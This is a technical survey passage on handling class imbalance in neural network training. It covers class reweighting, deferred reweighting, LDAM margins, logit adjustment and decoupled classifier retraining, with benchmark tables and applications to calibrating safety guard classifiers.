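L2 regularisation, a penalty on the size of the network's parameters, stops the logits from growing without limit, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored part of the effect of the class weights. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, does not limit the logits and did not restore the effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, also preserved some of the effect, though they could not say exactly how. The strength of the class weights therefore depends on a setting that has nothing to do with classes. L2 regularisation may also be unreliable. In a small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset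 Shift* (Vo, 2025) found that it restored the effect when cats and dogs were equally common in training but made no difference when they were not.

Stopping early also keeps class weights effective, and many developers do so without thinking about the weights. They usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, whereas Byrd and Lipton had to train their most heavily weighted versions for over 100 before the predictions stabilized.

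The argument doesn't apply to a single pass over the data, because the network computes the loss on each example before training on it and so can't have memorised the answer, unless the data contain copies. On average, each weighted step then moves the network toward lower weighted error on new data. However, a single pass doesn't add information about the rare class. With five rare examples and huge weights, the network takes five large steps in directions that may suit only those examples. Oversampling repeats rare examples even within a single pass, so the network can still memorise them.

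Weights also have a lasting effect when the model cannot fit all the data. Xu and colleagues show that in linear models the weights then partly determine the final solution, in effect shifting the boundary toward one class. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) reports a similar result for logistic regression, which amounts to a single final layer on fixed features. Reweighting moved the offset and left the direction of the boundary almost unchanged, so training without weights and then moving the threshold would give nearly the same classifier. If a weighted model beats an unweighted one at a threshold of 0.5, adjusting the unweighted model's threshold may therefore give the same improvement.

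### Switching the weights on late

Cao and colleagues noticed that networks learned worse features with reweighting or resampling than without them. They trained networks with reweighting, with resampling, and with neither, on versions of CIFAR-10 in which five classes had 100 times as many images as the other five. To compare the features, they froze them before the learning rate dropped and trained a new linear classifier on each set, using balanced data.

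Their remedy, deferred reweighting, uses the plain features and corrects for imbalance afterwards:

1. Train the whole network with equal weights at the usual high learning rate.
2. Wait until the schedule makes a late cut in the learning rate, then switch on the class weights.
3. Finish training the whole network at the low rate.

On CIFAR they switched the weights on after 160 of 200 epochs, and on iNaturalist 2018 after 60 of 90. Because the steps in the final stage are small, the network stays close to where the plain stage left it. The weights mainly move the boundaries between classes and adjust the features slightly. (Freezing the features altogether and retraining only the final layer takes the same idea further.)

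Before the switch, the network does worse on balanced test data than one trained with weights from the start, but afterwards it does better. A developer who compared the two runs halfway through would therefore pick the wrong one. Deferred resampling works about as well as deferred reweighting, with errors of 59.67% and 59.34% on CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 100, so the timing seems to matter more than the choice between resampling and reweighting. Kang and colleagues describe progressive balancing as a softer version of such schedules, and it was the best of their four sampling rules.

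### Larger margins for rare classes

Cao and colleagues combined deferral with a second method, the label-distribution-aware margin (LDAM) loss. LDAM trains the network to score the correct class well above the others on rare examples, because a few training examples show only roughly where a class ends. Class weights, by contrast, change how much an error counts.

The derivation starts from a standard type of bound on test error. Let $\gamma_j$ be the smallest margin among the training examples of class $j$. Up to constants and minor terms, the bound on the class's error is

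$$\text{error}_j \lesssim \frac{1}{\gamma_j \sqrt{n_j}}$$

so a class with few examples can make up for it with a large margin. With two classes, moving the boundary toward one increases the other's margin by the same amount, which keeps the sum $\gamma_1 + \gamma_2$ fixed. The best position minimises

$$\frac{1}{\gamma_1\sqrt{n_1}} + \frac{1}{\gamma_2\sqrt{n_2}}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\gamma_1^2\sqrt{n_1} = \gamma_2^2\sqrt{n_2}$, and therefore

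$$\gamma_j = \frac{C}{n_j^{1/4}}$$

At an imbalance ratio of 256, the rarest class gets a margin four times as wide as the most common one. To enforce this, the loss subtracts $\Delta_y = C/n_y^{1/4}$ from the correct class's logit during training:

$$\text{LDAM loss} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{\,z_j - (z_y - \Delta_y)}\Big)$$

The network has to overcome that handicap to reach a low loss. Cao and colleagues also fix the lengths of the feature and weight vectors, because otherwise the network could offset a fixed margin by scaling up its logits. They tune $C$ so that the largest margin is 0.5 on CIFAR and 0.3 on iNaturalist.

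The fourth root is less certain than the formula suggests. The derivation covers only two classes and is extended to 100 or 8,142 by analogy. A tighter kind of bound, which may hold for large networks, would give a cube root instead. Still, LDAM addresses the problem Byrd and Lipton found, that weights lose their effect once the network separates its training data. The derivation of its margins assumes this separation from the outset.

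### How well the two methods work

Cao and colleagues report these errors on balanced test sets. The first three columns are for long-tailed training sets with a ratio of 100. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small images in 200 classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 29.64% | 61.68% | 66.19% | 42.86% |
| Effective-number weights throughout | 27.63% | 66.01% | 72.72% | 38.88% (with focal loss) |
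| Deferred reweighting | 25.14% | 59.34% | 64.57% | 36.27% |
| Deferred reweighting and LDAM | 22.97% | 57.96% | 62.53% | 32.00% |

Reweighting classes throughout training reduced error on two datasets and increased it on the other two. Deferring the reweighting until late in training reduced error on all four, and adding LDAM reduced it further each time. Deferral with the same margin for every class had an error of 59.49% on CIFAR-100, no better than deferral alone, so LDAM's benefit comes from varying the margin by class.

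The iNaturalist result is the most impressive in the table, but also the least certain. Kang and colleagues could not reproduce it. Their plain network, which had the same design and was also trained for 90 epochs, reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 57.1% for the plain network of Cao and colleagues. Against that stronger baseline, the gain from deferral and LDAM falls from about 11 points to 6. With 200 epochs, the plain network reached 65.8%, about 2 points below the 68.0% that Cao and colleagues reported for deferral and LDAM after 90. The longer training favours the plain network in that last comparison, but the result suggests that some of the benefit of deferral and LDAM came from making up for short training.

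*A Unified Generalization Analysis of Re-Weighting and Logit-Adjustment for Imbalanced Learning* (2023) provides a better check on CIFAR, repeating the comparison with five random seeds. On CIFAR-100 at a ratio of 100, accuracy was 38.3% for plain training, 40.8% with deferred reweighting and 42.7% with deferred reweighting and LDAM, close to the original results. At a ratio of 10 the figures were 56.7%, 58.1% and 57.5%, so adding LDAM slightly reduced accuracy. Deferred reweighting alone is therefore safer when the imbalance is mild. The choice of optimiser mattered at least as much as either method. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for solutions where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, raised the accuracy of deferred reweighting at a ratio of 100 from 40.8% to 44.7%.

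Cao and colleagues also ran one test on text. They removed 90% of the negative reviews from a training set of IMDB film reviews, then trained a small recurrent network to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

| Training | Error on positive reviews | Error on negative reviews | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.86% | 70.78% | 36.82% |
| Resampling throughout | 7.12% | 45.88% | 26.50% |
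| Reweighting throughout | 5.20% | 42.12% | 23.66% |
| Deferred reweighting and LDAM | 4.91% | 30.77% | 17.84% |

Ordinary reweighting helped a lot here, perhaps because the imbalance was only about ten to one and the rare class still had about 1,250 reviews, assuming training used the usual half of the 50,000. This test is the closest to a safety classifier because it has two labels and written input. However, a classifier that misses 71% of negative reviews and only 3% of positive ones has a badly placed threshold, and the experiment doesn't show how much of that gap moving the threshold would have closed. The combined method did beat reweighting on both kinds of review, which moving the reweighted model's threshold could not have done.

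All of these tests measure balanced error, but margins can also be chosen for other class frequencies. If a developer knows how common each class will be in use, the margins become proportional to $(n'_j/n_j)^{1/4}$, where $n'_j$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of examples of class $j$ in the expected test data and the training data. Cao and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with training and test sets that were each imbalanced by a ratio of 100, but in different classes. In two random versions of the test, error was 14.40% and 12.95%, compared with 30.99% and 28.45% for plain training.

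### Later explanations for deferral

Cao and colleagues said they had no full theoretical explanation for why deferral works. *A Unified Generalization Analysis* offers one based on a new bound on balanced error. A class adds more to the bound if its weight is large, and less if the network gives a high score to the correct class even on that class's worst-fitted training example. Weighting from the start helps the rare classes but keeps the network from fitting the common ones well. Deferral lets it fit the common classes first and the rare ones afterwards, so neither group is left with very low scores. Training accuracies on CIFAR followed this pattern, and the runs in which common and rare classes ended up closer together also did better on test data. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't prove that deferral must work better, because a bound only limits how large the error can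 be.

Research on early training at first seems to support reweighting from the start. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without reweighting, the network separated the common digits from each other by step 40 and common from rare by step 150, but it didn't separate the two rare digits until step 183. With inverse-frequency loss weights, it learned all these distinctions more evenly, by about step 70.

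They then analysed a simplified model in which each example's features are free parameters. Rare classes there take about $\sqrt{R}$ times as long to learn as common ones, where $R$ is the imbalance ratio, so about 3 times as long at a ratio of 10 and 16 times at a ratio of 256. Weights proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_y}$ make the speeds roughly equal, which gives some theoretical support to a choice developers had made by trial and error. Training reaches the same end point with or without the weights.

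*A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion. When the training data underrepresent some regions of the input space, reweighting brings the training loss closer to the error on the whole population, but training long enough without weights can sometimes compensate.

These findings are compatible with deferring the reweighting, because Zhao and Thrampoulidis measured how soon a network separates the rare examples in its training set, while Cao and colleagues measured how useful its features are for new pictures. A network can separate ten rare training examples quickly by using details that don't generalise. Deferral also keeps the weighted stage short, so training probably ends before the weights lose their effect.

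### New weighting schemes in 2026

Recent work mostly replaces fixed weights with weights that respond to how training is going. Jagati, Tembhurne and colleagues (2026), in *Class-Confidence Aware Reweighting for Long-Tailed Learning*, combine class frequency with the confidence that focal loss uses. If $p$ is the probability given to the correct class and $f$ is the class's share of the data, the weight is

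$$\Omega = (e - f')^{\,\omega - p}, \qquad f' = \begin{cases} f & \text{if } p < \omega \\ 1 - f & \text{if } p \geq \omega \end{cases}$$

where $\omega$ is a chosen confidence level. Examples below that level get a weight above 1, and those above it get a weight below 1. The weight always stays within a narrow range, which avoids the instability of inverse-frequency weights. Jagati and colleagues report better accuracy on rare classes. But the formula hardly uses class frequency when there are many classes. The largest class in ImageNet-LT has only 1.1% of the images, so at equal confidence its weight differs from that of the smallest class by less than 1%. On such data the scheme is close to a gentle focal loss.

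Wang and colleagues start from a property of networks trained on balanced data. Late in training, such networks tend toward a symmetrical arrangement in which every class has the same average loss. Their method tries to bring about that equality on long-tailed data. In each batch it compares the average loss of class $c$, $L_c$, with the mean over classes, $\bar{L}$, and sets the weight to

$$w_c = \frac{\bar{L}\,L_c + \alpha}{L_c^2 + \alpha}$$

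where a larger $\alpha$ keeps the weight closer to 1. A second factor then raises the weight of classes that have appeared in few batches.

On CIFAR-100, the method reached 52.59%, 47.88% and 43.14% accuracy at ratios of 50, 100 and 200, which beat plain training by 6 to 7 points and the fixed weights by a wide margin. Why it works is less clear. The formula equalizes the weighted losses rather than the losses themselves, and it gives *less* weight to a class that the network finds hard. With $\alpha = 1$ and an average loss of 1, a class with a loss of 2 gets a weight of 0.6. Yet this formula alone raised accuracy at a ratio of 100 from 41.6% to 46.7%, while the factor for rarely seen classes alone raised it to 45.4%. The formula may help by damping the large, erratic steps that rare examples cause, but the experiments don't test that.

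The gains were smaller on ImageNet-LT. Overall accuracy rose from 44.1% to 46.4%, and accuracy on classes with fewer than 20 images was still only 8.3%. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, progressive balancing, which uses only class counts, had reached 47.2% overall and 19.4% on these rare classes from almost the same baseline. The new weights helped the rarest classes more when Wang and colleagues added them to GLMC, a method that relies on strong data augmentation (altered versions of the training images). Accuracy on those classes rose from 30.4% to 38.8%, but accuracy on the common ones fell 3 points.

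## Adjusting logits by class frequency

Deferred reweighting corrects for class frequency late in training. Logit adjustment can make the correction after training, because it needs only one subtraction per class. Statisticians had long used the technique on simpler models before Menon and colleagues applied it to deep networks and also built it into the training loss.

### From Bayes' rule to a subtraction

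A network trained with softmax cross-entropy estimates $P(y \mid x)$, while balanced error calls for the class with the highest $P(x \mid y)$. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

$$P(x \mid y) \propto \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)}$$

The missing factor, $P(x)$, is the same for every class and so can't change which class wins. If training has gone well, the logit $z_y$ equals $\log P(y \mid x)$ plus a constant shared by all classes. Taking logarithms then turns the division into a subtraction:

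$$\text{predicted class} = \arg\max_y \big(z_y - t \log \pi_y\big)$$

Here $\pi_y$ is the share of training examples in class $y$, and $t$ sets the strength of the correction. The derivation gives $t = 1$.

In the earlier example, a photograph is 100 times as probable under the smallest class in ImageNet-LT as under the largest. Because the prior favours the largest class by 256 to 1, a well-trained network gives that class a logit 0.94 higher than the smallest class's. The adjustment raises the smallest class's logit by 5.55 relative to the largest's, so it is now higher by 4.61, the natural logarithm of 100.

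The version inside the loss adds the log priors during training:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{z_y + t\log \pi_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + t\log \pi_j}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} \Big(\frac{\pi_j}{\pi_y}\Big)^{t} e^{z_j - z_y}\Big)$$

The offsets already account for class frequency, so the logits don't have to. After training, the developer drops the offsets and picks the class with the highest $z_y$. At $t = 1$, the loss in effect imposes a margin of 5.5 for the smallest class in ImageNet-LT over the largest, but no margin between two equally rare classes. LDAM's margin depends only on the size of the correct class.

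Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, derived the same loss at $t = 1$ and called it Balanced Softmax. They also warn that combining this loss with equal sampling of classes can make results worse, because near the end of training the combination weights classes by roughly $1/n_y^2$ instead of $1/n_y$. In ImageNet-LT, the smallest class would then get about 65,000 times the weight of the largest, instead of 256 times. Subtracting the log priors after training with the adjusted loss is also a mistake, because it too corrects for class frequency twice.

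### Fisher consistency

A loss is Fisher consistent for balanced error if the model that minimises its expected value also has the lowest possible balanced error. The definition assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. Menon and colleagues prove that the logit-adjusted loss has this property at $t = 1$. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (Cortes, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) proves that the loss has it at no other value of $t$.

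LDAM isn't guaranteed to minimize balanced error when classes overlap. Suppose one of two classes makes up 5% of examples. Balanced error is lowest if the classifier picks that class whenever its probability exceeds 5%. By the condition Menon and colleagues derive for two classes, LDAM with margins of $\pi_y^{-1/4}$, where $\pi_y$ is the frequency of class $y$, lowers the cut-off only from 50% to about 45%. Larger margins wouldn't fix this, since no pair of positive margins can bring the cut-off below one third.

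Weight normalisation, which divides each class's logit by a power of the length of its weight vector $w_y$, fails because dividing by a positive number cannot change a logit's sign. A rare class with a negative logit can therefore never overtake a class with a positive one. The method also relies on common classes having longer weight vectors. Menon and colleagues found this pattern with ordinary gradient descent with momentum, but not with Adam, the kind of optimiser developers usually choose for language models.

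A Fisher-consistent loss can still perform poorly. Inverse-frequency weighting is also Fisher consistent, but when Cortes and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 100, its balanced error was 62.2%, slightly worse than the 61.5% from plain training. Logit adjustment reached 56.2%, and a generalised version of it reached 53.7%. Their theory would have suggested that weighting does better than logit adjustment, because it bounds the excess balanced error by a factor that grows only as $1/\sqrt{\pi_{\min}}$ for weighting but as $1/\pi_{\min}$ for logit adjustment, where $\pi_{\min}$ is the prior of the rarest class.

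The effect of the adjusted loss can also fade with longer training, as the effect of class weights does. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, prove that for linear models on separable data, additive offsets stop affecting the direction of the boundary if training continues long enough. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) explains that this happens because training with the offsets is the same as ordinary training from different starting values of $b_y$, and on such data ordinary training ends at the same boundary wherever it starts. Multiplying the logits by class-dependent factors inside the loss has a lasting effect. Kini and colleagues combine these factors with additive offsets, because the factors alone can hurt rare classes early in training.

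### Results on four datasets

Menon and colleagues report these balanced errors, averaged over five runs. Both CIFAR sets have an imbalance ratio of 100.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-LT | iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 27.16% | 61.64% | 53.11% | 38.66% |
| LDAM without deferral | 26.65% | 60.40% | 52.15% | 35.42% |
| Weight normalisation, best strength | 21.50% | 58.76% | 49.37% | 34.10% |
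| Logit adjustment after training, $t = 1$ | 22.60% | 58.24% | 49.66% | 33.98% |
| Logit adjustment after training, best $t$ | 19.08% | 57.90% | 49.56% | 33.80% |
| Logit adjustment in the loss, $t = 1$ | 22.33% | 56.11% | 48.89% | 33.64% |

The subtraction after training takes almost no compute, yet at $t = 1$ it achieves 61% of the adjusted loss's improvement on CIFAR-100 and 82% to 94% on the other datasets. Much of the apparent failure to recognize rare classes was therefore a bias toward common ones, which a developer can remove without retraining. Most of the error remains, though, and the best method in the table still misclassifies almost half the test images on ImageNet-LT.

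Weight normalisation does nearly as well as logit adjustment here despite its theoretical flaw, but slightly better on ImageNet-LT when both are tuned after training. The rows for the best strength and best $t$ use the best possible values, which a developer might not find without the test set.

Deferred reweighting with LDAM has an error of 32.00% on iNaturalist, lower than that of the adjusted loss. Adding LDAM's margins to the adjusted loss lowered its error on iNaturalist to 31.56%, but raised its error on ImageNet-LT from 48.89% to 51.25%.

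### Calibration and the choice of $t$

How well the subtraction works depends on how well the classifier is calibrated, meaning how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated classifier is right on 70% of the inputs to which it gives 70% confidence, but deep networks are often overconfident and get fewer right.

Multiplying $\log \pi_y$ by a value of $t$ above 1 can make up for overconfidence. If a network's logits are all 1.5 times as large as they should be, dividing them by 1.5 and then subtracting $\log \pi_y$ gives the same predictions as leaving them alone and subtracting $1.5 \log \pi_y$. Tuning $t$ cut the error by 3.5 points on CIFAR-10, but by less than 0.4 points on the other three datasets.

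Sanchez Aimar, Jonnarth and colleagues (2022) point out in *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* that calibration is necessary but not sufficient for the correction to be exact. A safety classifier that gave every message a 1% probability of harm would be perfectly calibrated on traffic with 1% harmful messages, but no adjustment could make it useful.

They also give $t$ a second meaning. For a calibrated network, subtracting $t \log \pi_y$ is the right correction if the class priors in use are proportional to $\pi_y^{1-t}$. That means the training proportions at $t = 0$, equal classes at $t = 1$, and a reversed long tail at $t = 2$. If the developer knows the priors in use, there is no need to choose $t$ at all. The correction is then

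$$z_y + \log \frac{P_{\text{use}}(y)}{P_{\text{train}}(y)}$$

Suppose a safety classifier was trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, but only 1% of live messages are harmful. If it gives a message a 90% probability of being harmful, the odds are 9 to 1. Adjusting for the live class frequencies divides these odds by 99, which lowers the probability to about 8%.

### With two classes, only the threshold changes

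Now suppose the training data also contain 1% harmful messages, and let $p$ be the guard's estimated probability that a message is harmful. Logit adjustment at $t = 1$ flags the message if

$$\frac{p}{0.01} > \frac{1-p}{0.99}$$

which is true exactly when $p$ is above 1%. Without adjustment the cut-off is 50%, and at $t = 0.5$ it is 9.1%. Choosing $t$ is just a roundabout way of choosing a threshold.

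The adjustment at $t = 1$ adds the same 4.6 to the log-odds of every message, so it doesn't change their ranking, the precision-recall curve, the ROC curve (which plots recall against the false positive rate) or the areas under both curves. If adjustment after training raises a guard's recall, the unadjusted guard can reach the same recall at the same false positive rate with a lower threshold. Adjustment inside the loss can change the ranking, because a deep network may learn different features. Menon and colleagues expect no difference between the two methods for convex problems, such as fitting a final layer on fixed features.

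A cut-off of 1% is rarely what an operator wants. Of the messages that a calibrated guard scores at 2%, 98 in 100 are harmless, and the rule flags them all, because balanced error gives misses so much weight. An operator who knows the costs can set the threshold directly. Flagging a message is worthwhile if the expected cost of letting it through, $p \cdot C_{\text{miss}}$, exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm, $(1-p) \cdot C_{\text{alarm}}$. That gives

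$$p > \frac{C_{\text{alarm}}}{C_{\text{alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If one miss is as bad as ten false alarms, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. The threshold stays the same if harmful messages become rarer, but the operator has to update $p$ for the new prior. In the example of the guard trained on equal numbers, the message that first scored 90% would pass because its corrected probability is 8%.

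Setting a threshold by how harmful each type of error is requires calibrated scores, which many guard models don't provide. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang et al., 2024) tested nine guards on public benchmarks and measured their expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. For prompts, each guard's average error across the benchmarks ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. Most predictions from these two guards had a confidence above 90%. A guard can classify well and still be poorly calibrated. On prompts written to get around safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%.

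Liu and colleagues tried two ways to calibrate guard models without retraining them. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number, which the developer fits on labelled held-out data. Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. It measures the guard's probabilities on an input without content and divides the guard's probabilities on real inputs by them, which for two labels shifts the log-odds by a constant. Neither method changes how a two-label guard ranks its inputs. Temperature scaling worked better for classifying responses, and contextual calibration worked better for classifying prompts.

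An operator who caps the false positive rate doesn't need calibrated scores. They can score a sample of harmless messages and set the threshold so that only the allowed share scores above it, without using the class prior or $t$. With 10,000 harmless messages and a cap of 1%, the threshold falls just below the 100th highest score. With a cap of 0.1%, it depends on only ten messages, so the true false positive rate could easily be a third higher or lower than the cap.

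### Why many classes are different

With three or more classes, the adjustment can change how inputs rank as well as where the cut-off lies. Suppose a guard model has a separate label for each harm category and was trained on data with the class counts of the Llama Guard collection: 7,228 safe prompts, 1,750 about violence and hate, and 89 about self-harm. It gives two prompts the same 10% probability of self-harm, but assigns the remaining 90% to "safe" for the first prompt and to "violence and hate" for the second.

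Dividing by the priors and rescaling raises the probability of self-harm to 90% for the first prompt but only 69% for the second, because "safe" is a more common class and its probability shrinks more. The two prompts had equal self-harm scores before the adjustment, so no threshold on those scores could separate them.

Separate offsets also let a developer favour a single category. Raising the self-harm logit catches more self-harm prompts but doesn't change the relative scores of "safe" and "violence and hate". Lowering a single threshold for "unsafe" would flag more prompts of every kind.

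### The assumption behind the correction

All of these formulas assume, as noted earlier, that only the class priors change between training and use:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x \mid y) = P_{\text{use}}(x \mid y)$$

Statisticians call such a change label shift. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026), which builds on Balanced Softmax, notes that long-tailed recognition can be viewed as a label-shift problem as well as a shortage of examples.

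The assumption is plausible for a benchmark whose training and test photographs come from the same source. It is much less plausible for a broad class such as "harmful". Suppose 90% of the harmful training messages are insults and 10% are requests for weapons, and a guard catches 95% of the insults and 60% of the weapons requests. Its recall on that mixture is 91.5%. If the two kinds become equally common, recall falls to 77.5%, even if the overall share of harmful messages stays the same. Logit adjustment makes no correction in this case because the prior is still correct. Lowering the threshold could restore the recall, but it would also cause more false alarms.

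Adjusting logits by class frequency assumes that the inputs within each class have the same distribution in training and test data. Fine-tuning can break a similar condition on the network's features by changing those of rare classes differently in training and test data. Attackers deliberately break the assumption about inputs by searching for harmful ones that the classifier scores as safe. Reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss have no skewed class prior to subtract.

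### When there are few examples

The theory favours $t = 1$ for unlimited data, but rare classes have few examples. In *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026) studied the adjusted loss on limited data. They acknowledge that their loss is the same as that of Menon and colleagues, with $t$ renamed $\beta$, but they add an account of how ordinary training treats rare classes.

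The rarest classes have higher training error and a larger drop in accuracy from training to test data. On ImageNet-LT, a plain network recognised 8.8% of test images from these classes and only about twice that share of their training images. The network was therefore far from fitting all its training data. This may explain why the adjusted loss still works there, even though in theory its effect should fade on separable data.

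Plain networks also gave rare classes less total probability than their share of the training data, by 13% on ImageNet-LT and 72% on CIFAR-100 at a ratio of 100. The network in effect learns a steeper prior than the true one, so subtracting the true log prior corrects too little. Zhu and colleagues therefore try values of $t$ above 1. These are their accuracies on ImageNet-LT:

| Method | Over 100 images | 20 to 100 | Under 20 | Overall |
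|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 66.0% | 38.1% | 8.8% | 44.9% |
| Adjustment after training | 61.4% | 47.6% | 28.2% | 50.3% |
| Adjustment in the loss, $t = 1$ | 62.1% | 48.4% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| Adjustment in the loss, tuned $t$ | 61.1% | 49.2% | 32.9% | 51.6% |

Adjusting the logits provides most of the benefit, even without tuning $t$. Tuning adds half a point of overall accuracy and mainly shifts accuracy from common classes to rare ones. On Places-LT, raising $t$ from 1.1 to 1.6 increased accuracy on the rarest classes from 20.4% to 29.4% and reduced it on the common ones from 35.5% to 31.2%. Overall accuracy on the test images peaked at 1.3, which was also the selected value, so the reported gain is probably slightly too high.

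The explanation is also incomplete. At the same imbalance ratio, the shortfall in probability was much larger on CIFAR-100 than the 20% on CIFAR-10, but tuning gained only 0.4 points on CIFAR-100, compared with 2.4 on CIFAR-10. Tuning $t$ also can't make up for missing examples. On a dataset of cropped objects with an imbalance ratio of 50,550, where some classes have a single training image, it raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 2.4% to 3.3%.

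### When the right correction depends on the input

Logit adjustment adds the same amount to a class's logit for every input. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Logit Adjustment*, show when that can't work. They imagine a classifier trained on many cats and few leopards:

| Photograph | Probability of cat | Probability of leopard | Shift toward leopard needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard, clearly visible | 56% | 44% | More than 0.24 |
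| Leopard, distant and partly hidden | 70% | 30% | More than 0.85 |
| Cat | 67% | 33% | Less than 0.71 |

A fixed offset per class provably gives the best possible ranking if the error in the network's logits, relative to the ideal ones, is constant for each class. It fails if two inputs need incompatible shifts between the same pair of classes. Here, one input needs a shift above 0.85 and the other needs one below 0.71, so no single shift works for both. Because the network has few leopards to learn from, its leopard scores are erratic as well as too low, and an offset corrects only the underestimation.

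Their method, REPAIR, reorders the network's ten highest-scoring classes without changing the network. It learns an offset for each class, plus a correction based on the competing classes' score gaps, relative frequencies and sometimes similarity. On ImageNet-LT, counting only images whose correct class was among the ten, accuracy was 54.4% without correction, 61.5% with logit adjustment at a tuned $t$, 61.8% with learned offsets and 62.0% with REPAIR. The correction for competing classes added only 0.2 points to learned offsets, so a fixed offset per class is evidently good enough on this dataset.

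The correction for competing classes helped more on text. Wang, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on four text datasets. On three of them, REPAIR scored 0.8 to 1.8 points higher than learned offsets overall and 1.8 to 5.5 points higher on rare classes. It gained almost nothing on the fourth, which labels emotions. The largest gain, from 66.2% to 85.6% on a test of rare-disease diagnosis, was measured on only 32 cases.

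REPAIR needs labelled held-out examples, which are scarce for the classes it is meant to help. It also offers little to a guard with only two labels, "safe" and "unsafe". There is then only one score gap, and frequency and similarity are the same for every input, so the correction depends only on the original score.

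## Training the features and the final layer separately

In decoupled training, the developer first trains the whole network on the natural data, then freezes the features and rebalances the weight vectors $w_y$ that turn features into logits. This rebalancing changes more than subtracting log priors, which changes one number per class, but it still affects only the final layer.

Nobody knew whether resampling and reweighting helped rare classes by producing better features or only by moving the boundaries between classes, so Kang and colleagues tested this.

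### Building new classifiers on frozen features

Kang and colleagues trained the same network under each of the four sampling rules described earlier (ordinary, square-root, equal and progressive). They then froze the features and compared several ways of building a classifier on top:

1. Classifier retraining discards the final layer and trains a new one from random weights for 10 epochs, drawing every class equally often.
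2. Nearest class mean averages the features of each class's training images and assigns a new image to the class with the closest average. It needs no further training.
3. Weight normalisation keeps the final layer but shrinks its longer weight vectors more than its shorter ones.
4. Learned scaling keeps the direction of every weight vector and learns one multiplier per class, again with equal sampling.

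Features from ordinary sampling gave the best overall accuracy, although they weren't the best for classes with over 100 images. These are the results for ordinary sampling on ImageNet-LT, with a network called ResNeXt-50:

| Classifier | Over 100 images | 20 to 100 | Under 20 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original final layer | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
| Nearest class mean | 56.6% | 45.3% | 28.1% | 47.3% |
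| Retrained | 61.5% | 46.2% | 27.0% | 49.5% |
| Weight normalisation | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.7% | 49.4% |
| Learned scaling | 60.2% | 47.2% | 30.3% | 49.9% |

All five rows use features learned the same way, so the features already contained much of what the network needed to recognise rare classes, but the original final layer made poor use of it. Retraining also beat progressive balancing, the best of the four sampling rules for ordinary training, by about 2 points.

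It did not clearly beat logit adjustment. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, subtracting log priors gained slightly more for less work.

Kang and colleagues got the highest overall accuracy, 49.5%, when they froze the features and retrained only the classifier in the second stage. Retraining the last block of layers as well gave 48.9%. Retraining the whole network gave 48.8% at a tenth of the standard learning rate and 46.3% at the standard rate. Retraining the whole network at the lower rate closely resembles deferred resampling, so freezing the features added less than a point to what deferral could achieve.

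Using a more flexible classifier lowered accuracy. On ImageNet-LT, accuracy fell from 49.4% with a single final layer to 48.0% with two layers and 47.7% with three. On iNaturalist 2018, it fell from 68.2% with one layer to 61.2% with two. Many classes have only a few images, and extra layers probably make those images easier to memorise.

Results on the other benchmarks were mostly similar. Retraining the classifier raised accuracy from 30.2% to 36.7% on Places-LT and from 61.7% to 65.2% on iNaturalist. Nearest class mean did worse than the plain network on iNaturalist, at 58.2%. Training the features for 200 epochs instead of 90 helped about as much as rebalancing the classifier. Longer training and weight normalisation together brought accuracy on iNaturalist to 69.3%.

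### Weight normalisation depends on the optimiser

Weight normalisation replaces each weight vector with

$$\tilde{w}_y = \frac{w_y}{\|w_y\|^{\tau}}$$

At $\tau = 0$ the weight vectors are unchanged, and at $\tau = 1$ they all have the same length. Apart from the small offset $b_y$, a logit is the length of the weight vector times the length of the feature vector times the cosine of the angle between them. A class with a long weight vector can therefore have the highest logit even when the features point more closely toward another class.

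Suppose the weight vector of a common class has length 2 and that of a rare class has length 1. An image's feature vector has length 10, and its cosine with the weight vector is 0.5 for the common class and 0.8 for the rare one. The logits are 10 and 8, so the classifier predicts the common class. At $\tau = 0.7$, the value Kang and colleagues chose for ImageNet-LT, the logits become 6.2 and 8, so it predicts the rare one.

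Normalising the final layer's weight vectors helps only if common classes have longer vectors than rare ones. Menon and colleagues found this pattern under stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum but not under Adam. In the small image networks they trained with Adam, vector length was either unrelated to class frequency or greater for rarer classes. In the second case, normalisation shrinks the logits of the rare classes it is supposed to help.

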